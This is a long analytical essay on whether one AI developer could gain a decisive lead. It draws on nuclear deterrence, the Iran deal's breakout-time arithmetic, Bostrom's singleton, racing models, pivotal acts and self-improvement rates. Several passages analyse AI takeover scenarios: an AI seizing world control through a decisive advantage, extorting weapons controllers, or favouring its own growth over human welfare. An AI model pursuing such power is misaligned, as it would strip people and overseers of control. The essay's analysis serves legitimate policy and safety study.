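Even if the hardware for a disarming strike were cheap, a leader might not dare to use it. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 submarines, launchers and silos, with a 99% chance of success against each. If the chances are independent, it will destroy all of them only 37% of the time. They may not be independent, since a sensing method that works on one submarine may work on all of them, but then a single unnoticed countermeasure could also defeat the whole attack. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds reliably, because thousands of steps must go right and nobody can rehearse them. He concedes that this argument would not apply to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons.

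Some think an attack need not destroy every missile. According to Winter-Levy, American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way has a higher k and might be tempted by a strike that destroys 295 of 300 missiles. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the moral barrier to striking first. The value of k also depends on the stakes, since a leader who expects to gain control of the world might accept losses that he would refuse over a border dispute.

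Much then depends on whether an AI lead grows faster than rivals can adapt. A temporary gap has opened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy worries most about AI that suddenly gets more out of data a country already collects, because rivals might not notice. The satellites, drones and interceptors Pimpale describes would be more thorough, but would take years to build in plain view. The fourth premise requires an attack that is both nearly complete and a surprise, and each of these routes offers only one of the two. A fast takeoff might combine them, and Lalwani says this could change the calculation.

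On present evidence, the premise is unlikely to hold against a large nuclear power that keeps adapting. It is more plausible against a country with few launchers and no submarines at sea.

According to a commentary from the research institute LawAI, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back. Pimpale's examples include building larger arsenals, relying more on launching at the first warning, and trying to sabotage the leader's AI projects. A rival might take any of these steps because it wrongly believed its deterrent was failing, so the leader could provoke a war over a capability it did not have.

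### Luck and the number of powers

Luck may have helped keep the nuclear peace. The Cuban Missile Crisis brought the world to the brink of a third world war (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

We cannot determine from the record since 1949 how dangerous the arrangement was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the world would have had a 93% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026. At 1% a year, it would have had a 46% chance. Only much higher risks are hard to reconcile with the outcome, since at 5% a year the chance would have been about 2%. A defender of the sole-developer argument can fairly say that a balance with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe is not a safe exit. But a monopolist can also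 have accidents, so the risks under the two arrangements need to be compared.

AI could also make nuclear accidents more likely, even if it gives no country the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Kristensen and Norris estimated that in 2013 roughly 1,800 American and Russian warheads stood ready to launch within 5 to 15 minutes of an order. Governments that fear losing their weapons have the most reason to keep them on such alert. If AI makes them doubt that their forces would survive, they may also order mobile launchers to drive faster or let lower-ranking officers authorise a launch. Winter-Levy warns that both measures would make accidents more likely.

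Another objection to the comparison is that there are few nuclear powers. By 2013 only nine countries had nuclear weapons, and two of them, the United States and Russia (including the Soviet Union), had built about 97% of all the warheads ever made. The superpowers also supported treaties restricting the spread of nuclear weapons. Deterrence is easier when a threatened country knows who might attack it and the attacker has cities to lose. Fearon thinks the greater danger from AI may be that it helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Threats of retaliation work poorly on people who are hard to identify or willing to die.

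This objection limits what the nuclear case can support, but it isn't an argument for a single developer. The rules against proliferation left several rival nuclear powers in place and tried to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a similar arrangement for AI, a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military systems from civilian ones. The cartel would still have to prevent cheating among its members and keep outsiders from catching up.

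### After New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the Department of Energy's *Stockpile Numbers in Support of New START* (2011), it also required them to exchange and publish their total numbers of warheads on deployed land-based and submarine missiles and those counted for bombers. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending those legal limits and duties.

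The practical change was smaller, because Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty also left out shorter-range weapons and warheads in storage, and it did not require either country to destroy warheads. Second-strike capability does not depend on the treaty either, since a submarine at sea is as hard to find as before.

The two countries have lost a firm limit on how fast the balance can shift. Either can now move stored warheads onto its existing missiles without breaking a treaty, and the other will have to estimate how many. If one of them fears that AI is making its forces easier to find, adding warheads is an obvious response, because it raises N and a disarming strike then has to destroy a larger share of the arsenal. The other side may see this as preparation for an attack and add warheads of its own.

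## The Iran nuclear deal and breakout time

The nuclear deal Iran made in July 2015 is a closer precedent for a cap on AI than New START is. New START limited two countries that had built nuclear weapons decades earlier, while a cap on AI would have to hold developers below a threshold that none of them has crossed yet. In its deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, Iran accepted close inspection and limits on its uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions.

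The negotiators used breakout time to express how far below the threshold Iran would be. The White House defined it as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb, for one weapon. Analysts differ on how much is enough. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) uses the 25 kg of highly enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts as significant, while the Washington advocacy institute JINSA (2022) puts the minimum at 20 kg.

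American negotiators had instructions to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Barack Obama's National Security Council, later explained that a year was meant to leave time for an international response. JINSA thought the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively if breakout time were less than two months.

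### How the calculation works

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Centrifuges separate the two by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. Breakout time therefore depends on how much separation the centrifuges can do in a day, how much enriched uranium the country already has, and how enriched that uranium is.

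Enrichment percentages are a poor guide to how much work remains to reach weapons grade. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, the limit in the deal, centrifuges must remove about 810 of the other atoms. They must remove 965 to reach 20% and 992 to reach 90%, which is weapons grade, so going from 20% to 90% means removing only 27 more. The Arms Control Association estimates that enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

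Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. By this formula, 25 kg of 90% uranium takes about 4,800 units starting from natural uranium (with waste at 0.3%). Starting from 3.67% it takes 1,300, from 20% about 390, and from 60% only 100 (with waste at the natural level).

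The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, for ten years. For fifteen years, it could stockpile no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. That stockpile contains about a third of the uranium-235 in one weapon, so Iran would have had to produce most of the uranium-235 from natural uranium, and would have needed about 3,900 units of enrichment work in total. If that work took a year, each centrifuge would have done just under 0.8 units.

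Before the deal, Iran had more than 10,000 centrifuges running and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, ample feed for a bomb. At the same rate per machine, those centrifuges would have done the remaining 1,300 units in about two months. This agrees with the official American estimate at the time of two to three months.

The next table keeps the deal's 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of gas, and changes only the enrichment level.

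| Enrichment of the 300 kg | Work left for one weapon (units) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% (the deal) | 3,900 | 12 months |
| 5% | 3,400 | 10 months |
| 20% | 390 | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 100 | 10 days |

These times exclude losses and the weeks Iran might need to rearrange its centrifuges. Even so, a 20% limit would have cut the twelve months to just over one, though 20% sounds far from 90%. Each kilogram would have needed less further work, and 300 kg would have been enough for a weapon without any natural uranium.

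Adding centrifuges shortens breakout time more evenly, since twice as many machines do the work in half the time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that if the stockpile stayed at 300 kg, Iran would need 13 times the permitted capacity to break out in four weeks.

Once Iran had enough enriched uranium for a bomb, it would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape a core and build a device to detonate it. American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that these steps would take about a year, but that Iran could do them while it was still enriching uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The steps are easier to hide than enrichment, so negotiators had good reason to base breakout time on the material alone. But this meant that the later fall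 in breakout time overstated how much closer Iran had come to a usable weapon.

### From a year to a week

Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. American intelligence still put breakout time at about a year in January 2019, because Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits in steps, with more uranium, higher enrichment and then better centrifuges. The Arms Control Association (2021) estimated that by December 2020 breakout time was close to where it had been before the talks.

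| Date | Breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015, before the deal | 2 to 3 months | The White House |
| January 2019, Iran complying | About 1 year | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| December 2020 | 3 to 4 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Congressional Research Service |

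By 2025 Iran could also have made several bombs' worth of material almost as quickly as one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* estimated that one plant could produce enough for seven weapons in three weeks.

Returning to the deal would not have restored the full year of breakout time, according to State Department officials cited by the Congressional Research Service, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Iran could have given up the centrifuges and shipped out the uranium, but its engineers would have kept the experience.

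### Secret cheating and open withdrawal

A country can escape a cap by cheating in secret, which inspection guards against, or by leaving openly. The United States long thought that if Iran tried to build a bomb, it would probably use a hidden plant, but the one-year estimate covered only a breakout at declared plants.

The limits on declared uranium still helped against hidden plants. If Iran had secretly installed 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges, they would have needed more than six years to produce material for one weapon from natural uranium. Starting with uranium enriched to 60%, the same machines would need seven weeks. Under the deal, Iran had no such supply, and inspectors tracked the uranium it did have.

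American and IAEA officials said they were confident of detecting a breakout at declared or secret sites, and neither group has publicly described any evidence of covert enrichment. But in June 2025 the IAEA's board found that since 2019 Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). These failures breached Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency, which is separate from the 2015 deal and much older. They are a reason to distrust Iran's declarations, but they did not end the 2015 limits.

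The deal broke down through open withdrawal, and the United States withdrew first. Sanctions were to return automatically if Iran broke the rules, but inspections could not keep the United States in the deal. Iran then publicly abandoned the limits and notified the IAEA of its breaches. The Arms Control Association interpreted this in 2020 as pressure on the remaining parties to deliver sanctions relief. Iran did not stop the extra monitoring that the deal required until February 2021.

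The Iran nuclear deal failed to survive a change of government, which is different from the failure expected under the sole-developer argument, where someone breaks a cap on seeing a chance to pull ahead. The deal's nuclear limits applied only to Iran, so the United States could not pull ahead by leaving. Iran was close to having enough material for a bomb for years but did not take the final step. Verification had worked well enough for outsiders to follow the decline in breakout time almost month by month. A mutual cap on AI might do better, since a country that left it would also free its rivals from the limits. The United States did not face that risk in 2018, although a leader confident of winning the race might accept it.

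The slow decline in breakout time also made it harder to respond, because no single step in enrichment from 3.67% to 60% was a breakout and there was never an obvious day to act. Once breakout time was down to a week, other countries could no longer plan to wait for a dash and then stop it, so governments that were unwilling to rely on Iran's restraint had to act before one began.

### After the strikes

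Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Being close to a bomb had not protected Iran, which had frightened its enemies without gaining any means of nuclear retaliation. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025, and that Iran came to see open displays of the programme as more likely to invite an attack than deter one.

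Nobody outside Iran knows how much time the strikes gained. A leaked American assessment estimated the setback in months, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described severe damage at all three sites the United States hit, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the first attacks began, but it can no longer confirm how much there is or where it is. It has not seen the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021. In 2025 Iran declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA did not know its exact location. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into that plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report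 says* (2026). Any figure for breakout time is a guess without knowing the size of the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges. American and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has not resumed, and in a June memorandum with the United States Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons.

The IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes. In 2026 it gained access only to the Bushehr power station. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). Members of Iran's parliament have drafted bills to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*,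 though the state has not decided to leave. The strikes may have lengthened breakout time, but they also ended the inspections that would have helped measure any increase.

### What carries over to AI

The second premise of the sole-developer argument is that breakout from a cap is quick. Iran needed a year to break out under one set of limits and a week without them, so negotiators could partly choose the speed of breakout. AI developers could likewise gain more time to respond to a breakout by agreeing to stop further below the dangerous level, and plans for an AI pause such as *AI 2040: Plan A* use breakout time for this purpose. But better algorithms would shorten that time even under a fixed limit on computing power, much as Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges shortened its breakout time.

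Breakout time cannot be calculated the same way for AI. Enrichment follows known physics, and the main technical disputes about Iran were over details such as how well its newer centrifuges worked. Those disputes alone spread the June 2020 estimates from three months to six. For AI, no formula connects the size of a training run to a decisive lead, and nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is a single one. A cap that its designers believe to be a year away from danger might be a month away, or ten years. They could set a lower cap to leave a wide margin for error, but that would give up more of AI's potential benefits to medicine or the economy, making the cap harder to agree on and more tempting to abandon.

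AI models are also harder to track than uranium because they can be copied. If Iran had moved enriched uranium from a declared plant to a hidden one while inspectors were still at work, the inspectors would have found some missing. A developer that copies a trained model to a secret data centre still has the original to show them. It would need chips to train the copy further, and inspectors may be able to count those, much as they counted centrifuges. But the secret project could start from the best model the cap allows, which is like starting from enriched uranium instead of natural uranium. For Iran's thousand hypothetical centrifuges, that head start cut breakout time from six years to seven weeks.

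## Bostrom's argument from a decisive lead to a single power

The nuclear cases give little support to the first premise of the sole-developer argument, that the leader gains an advantage its rivals cannot undo. For AI, the premise rests mostly on theory, much of it Nick Bostrom's. He described a singleton, a world with a single power at the top, in a paper, and argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that one AI project might become that power.

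### A lead longer than a takeoff

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises Bostrom's chapter on whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. The answer depends mainly on how the gap between the leading project and the next one compares with the length of the takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it.

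Suppose the follower begins its takeoff six months after the leader. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before the follower starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for nine and a half years.

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. (Other writers also call a takeoff of weeks or months fast.) He found that the leader in earlier technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union launched a satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed about four months later. The Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one. A fast takeoff would be shorter than these gaps, so the first project would almost certainly finish before any other caught up. In a slow takeoff, several projects would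 advance together and none would get far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

A project can gain a decisive lead even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. If each project's capability doubles every d months and the gap is g months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(g/d). With a six-month gap, that factor is 2 if capability doubles every six months and 64 if it doubles every month. The factor shrinks if doublings slow down. If they speed up as AI improves, it keeps growing, and Bostrom notes that a project starting just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

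Comparing the gap with the length of the takeoff leaves out the time a winner needs to turn ability into power. If both projects' takeoffs last equally long, the follower finishes one gap after the leader, however short the takeoffs are. A leader six months ahead whose takeoff lasts a day still has only six months to dominate or disable its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would overcome even nuclear deterrents, partly through robot factories making interceptors and drones. He also says that militaries without it would be outclassed "within a matter of years". But a rival a year behind would have its own superintelligence by then. The leader would therefore need something quicker than an industrial build-up, such as a cyberattack that crippled the rival's project.

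A project with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it, as the United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union before 1949. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of humans to use such an advantage to take control. A reader of Grace's post attributes this partly to risk aversion: the United States would probably have declined an even chance of world hegemony or destruction, but an AI without human risk aversion might accept it. If so, the AI would be the single power, and its developer would hold power only as long as it controlled the AI.

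### One power and one developer

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top of a singleton must have two powers. It must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it must control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Possible examples are a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

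Bostrom uses "agency" broadly. If all advanced societies came to share the same basic values, they would form a singleton without any central government. A moral code could also be a singleton, if it required its followers to favour one another and if monitoring and enforcement worked well enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone. The code would have to be demanding enough to coordinate all of world society. Inside a singleton, many independent groups could still pursue their own goals, as they do in a liberal democracy.

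A treaty whose members enforce it on one another resembles the moral code, though Bostrom's paper does not mention treaties. Such a treaty could count as a singleton if it governed enough of world affairs. A treaty that only capped AI probably would not, because its members would keep their own taxes, borders and armies. It would solve one coordination problem, whereas all singletons can solve global coordination problems in general.

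A world under a single power therefore need not have a single AI developer. A world republic could license ten competing laboratories and close any that broke its rules. Conversely, a laboratory owned jointly by sovereign states could be the only developer without being a singleton, since its owners could still go to war with each other. An AI race would produce both a single power and a single developer if the winner used its lead to stop everyone else. Bostrom treats this as one of several routes to a singleton, along with gradual political integration and a catastrophe that builds support for world government. He thought a singleton more likely than not to form eventually, but gave no date. One that formed gradually might come long after the AI race had been won or had ended in disaster.

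Bostrom wanted a good singleton partly because it could prevent dangerous arms races. He also thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance or mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. That would make it stable against shocks, but a bad singleton would last just as long. A state that ruins its economy today may lose people to other countries, learn from those countries or be overtaken by them, but a singleton would have no other countries to provide these corrections.

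*Superintelligence* also considers international collaboration on AI. In *Superintelligence 28*, from the same reading group as Grace's summary, Miles Brundage points out that a highly secretive joint project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process. A slow takeoff would weaken the case for a joint laboratory as well as the case for winning the race, because states would have less to fear from a rival slightly ahead and a secret laboratory would have more time to leak.

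### How the number of rivals affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a more direct reason to want fewer developers. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and ends the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

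A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value of µ sets how much ability matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 2, the difference in ability between the best possible team and the worst is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

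Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

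se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

The calculation changes when the teams know each other's capabilities. If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 and full enmity, the weaker team can win by setting its safety just over 0.2 below the leader's. It has reason to do so because any chance of success is worth more to it than losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1.

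The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Teams | Disaster risk if no capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If all are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more information makes a disaster more likely, and so do more teams, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

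The information result is a reason to worry about verification only if inspections reveal capability, because the model covers no other kind of information. Inspectors enforcing a cap would mainly report whether its members were complying, which the model doesn't represent, but their inspections might reveal capability too. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust.

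Mergers reduce risk in most versions of the model, but so does reducing enmity. If five teams halve their enmity to e = 0.5, with µ still at 2, the three risks fall to 20%, 44% and 45%. These are all lower than the risks for three teams at full enmity, so halving enmity reduces risk more than merging the five teams into three.

In the model, a sole developer would do better still, because a team with nobody to beat has no reason to cut safety. This follows from the assumption that a team can always make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. A real sole developer might cause a disaster because it did not know how to make its AI safe, or because its owners were impatient. Teams in the model also cannot choose to stop, so every race ends with someone building the AI. The model therefore cannot show whether one developer is safer than several that keep to a cap.

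### Whether advances would stay with one project

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a runaway leader in a long exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to Grace, Hanson thinks the dispute is about whether AI still has "architectural" innovations to come, meaning changes in overall design that make a very large difference. He never saw one in his nine years as an AI researcher. He found that reasonable designs performed about equally well and that getting many details right mattered more. If progress consists of many small improvements, no project will discover most of them, and each can copy or buy what it lacks.

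Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built cities and rockets. If a modest design change can have such large effects, one project might be the first to find one, and an AI that then improved itself would have little need of anyone else's discoveries.

Large language models have so far developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies reaching similar abilities by similar methods. But human researchers did most of that work. Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once AI does the research, so the past few years cannot settle it.

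Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by hoarding them, and that a small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

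One reader replied that a project could dominate without outproducing the world, by overpowering the major armies or stealing what others produced. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI seemed better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to be robbed by it. Budgets have grown since 2014, however, and a project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold rise to match Christiano's figure. Christiano also conceded that if AI research suddenly became much more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

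Selling AI widely would also divide the power it brings, so a company could be the only developer without becoming a dominant power. Grace points out that copies of one company's AI could together be more capable than humanity and still confer no strategic advantage, because the customers who controlled them would have different goals.

Rivals who have fallen behind can also combine. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* reports a common view that coalitions would offset the front-runner's technological edge, although its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes this. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of when a coalition could work. If m followers are all g months behind and can simply add their capabilities together, they match the leader as long as

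m ≥ 2^(g/d).

If capability doubles every three months, a six-month gap is two doublings, and four followers together can therefore make up for it. If capability doubles every month, the same gap is six doublings, and the coalition would need 64 members. Real coalitions would do worse, since their members would have to share secrets and agree on a plan.

If coalitions and copying do prevent any one AI from dominating, the world may settle into a balance among several AI powers. A defective AI would then be less likely to bring down everyone, because others could contain it, and developers could learn from its failure before building the next. Being a few months behind would also matter less, so developers would have less reason to cut corners. These safety benefits depend on defence roughly keeping pace with attack, since containment comes too late if one rogue system can do irreparable damage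 by itself. Competition might also favour the AIs that devoted the least to human welfare and the most to their own growth. The balance would remove the fear of losing everything, but it would not by itself stop the racing.

### One act to stop all others

Yudkowsky has a different reason for thinking that one project would have to dominate. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. Even if the leader's AI is safe, one of theirs may not be. He concludes that someone must use a powerful AI to stop the others from building dangerous AI, which he calls a pivotal act. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He thinks no milder act would work, and that any AI able to do this would itself be dangerous.

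This version of the argument does not require a fast takeoff or a large lead, provided the leader can act before the next developer arrives. But a pivotal act need not leave a sole developer in charge. A list of pivotal acts quoted in the forum discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* includes enhancing human intelligence and preventing all hostile superintelligences, even if only temporarily. Burning every GPU in the world would stop every developer until the chips were replaced.

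In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch accepts that unsafe AI could cause extinction and that someone would probably build it if the world let other projects continue. He denies that the first developer must therefore attack the rest. Before it has an AI powerful enough to do so, it will probably have other AIs with surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who then help regulate the field. Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to build and use them.

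He argues that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. Staff who change jobs will tell other companies about it, and those companies will hurry to finish first because they fear an attack on their property and perhaps on their employees. The developer will also have to hire people comfortable with attacking outsiders, and these people may come to distrust one another.

The payoffs used earlier for two developers under a cap show how large this effect could be. With a 20% chance that the first AI escapes control, each developer had to be 44% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If each expects the winner to destroy its laboratory, and so values losing at −5 instead of −1, the required confidence rises to 71%. This would make an agreement harder to keep, even though the plan is meant to deal with the failure of agreements.

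One commenter on Critch's essay doubted that outsiders would act, writing that "humanity should do X" is not a plan and that people favour acting alone because they have given up on persuading global institutions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy questioned acting alone, arguing that every government would treat a company that had melted the world's GPUs as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. The company would have to defend itself against them and keep stopping them from rebuilding, which would require something close to world domination.

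In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many states and companies could bring about a similar result piece by piece. His example was a more secure internet, with a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would monitor every computer in the world, and what the network's operators would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures were.

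Yudkowsky's questions apply to any arrangement meant to stop every dangerous project, whether many states run it or one developer does. Sharing the work among many states removes the fear that one company is about to seize control, but those who refuse to take part must still be coerced. Yudkowsky later accepted such coercion in a proposal under which no developer would win the race. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for immediate multinational agreements to shut down all large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and he was willing to have states bomb data centres that defied them.

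## Self-improving AI and the size of a first mover's lead

Bostrom's argument for a single power depends on how long takeoff would last, and in 2014 he had little to go on except earlier technology races. Researchers have since built models of takeoff itself, focusing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because ideas may become harder to find or research may have to wait for something AI cannot supply.

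In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops that run through software, chip technology and the whole chain of AI production. The software loop is the most likely way for one developer to pull ahead by itself, because a company could run it inside its own data centres without waiting for the many firms in several countries that make its chips.

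### When research speeds itself up

Forethought, the research organisation that published *Three types of intelligence explosion*, has modelled the software loop. Its models depend heavily on r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research put into it doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. If r is 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI also works twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 30% less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so it takes twice as long.

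The next table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At r = 2, an infinite number of doublings would take less than three and a half months, though a real project would run into physical limits first. Even at r = 0.8, the software improves a thousandfold in about two years, which may be too quick for governments that need a year to agree on a response.

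AI doesn't yet do all the research, so estimates of r have to come from the past. Cunningham and colleagues show that under steady growth it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both measured as logarithms. (Software efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.)

An automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives figures for AI laboratories. Read as logarithms, they mean that computing power grew about 3.7 times a year, the number of researchers 2.3 times and software efficiency 3 times. With a weight of two-thirds on computing power and one-third on researchers, research effort grew about 3.16 times a year. So

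r = ln 3 / ln 3.16 ≈ 0.95

This is close enough to 1 that the answer depends on which estimate of software progress one uses. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates, and the table divides each by the same growth in research effort.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | r | r if experiments do not get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3 times | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 times | 1.09 | 0.36 |
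| 10 times | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The two lower estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, while the others cover the whole process. The middle column assumes that better software helps with both parts of research, because a laboratory can run more AI researchers on the same chips and each experiment needs less computing power. If experiments need as much computing power as before, better software helps only with the researchers' one-third share. All four values are then well below 1, including the one based on the fastest progress. Whether research can advance without more chips therefore matters more than how fast software has been improving.

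### Whether computing power sets the pace

Machine learning research relies on experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Sceptics of a software explosion think that if a laboratory had millions of AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of those researchers would be left waiting for results.

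Economists have a standard formula for this sort of limit. Let K be computing power, L research labour and Y the speed of progress, all equal to 1 today. If K and L have equal weight,

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

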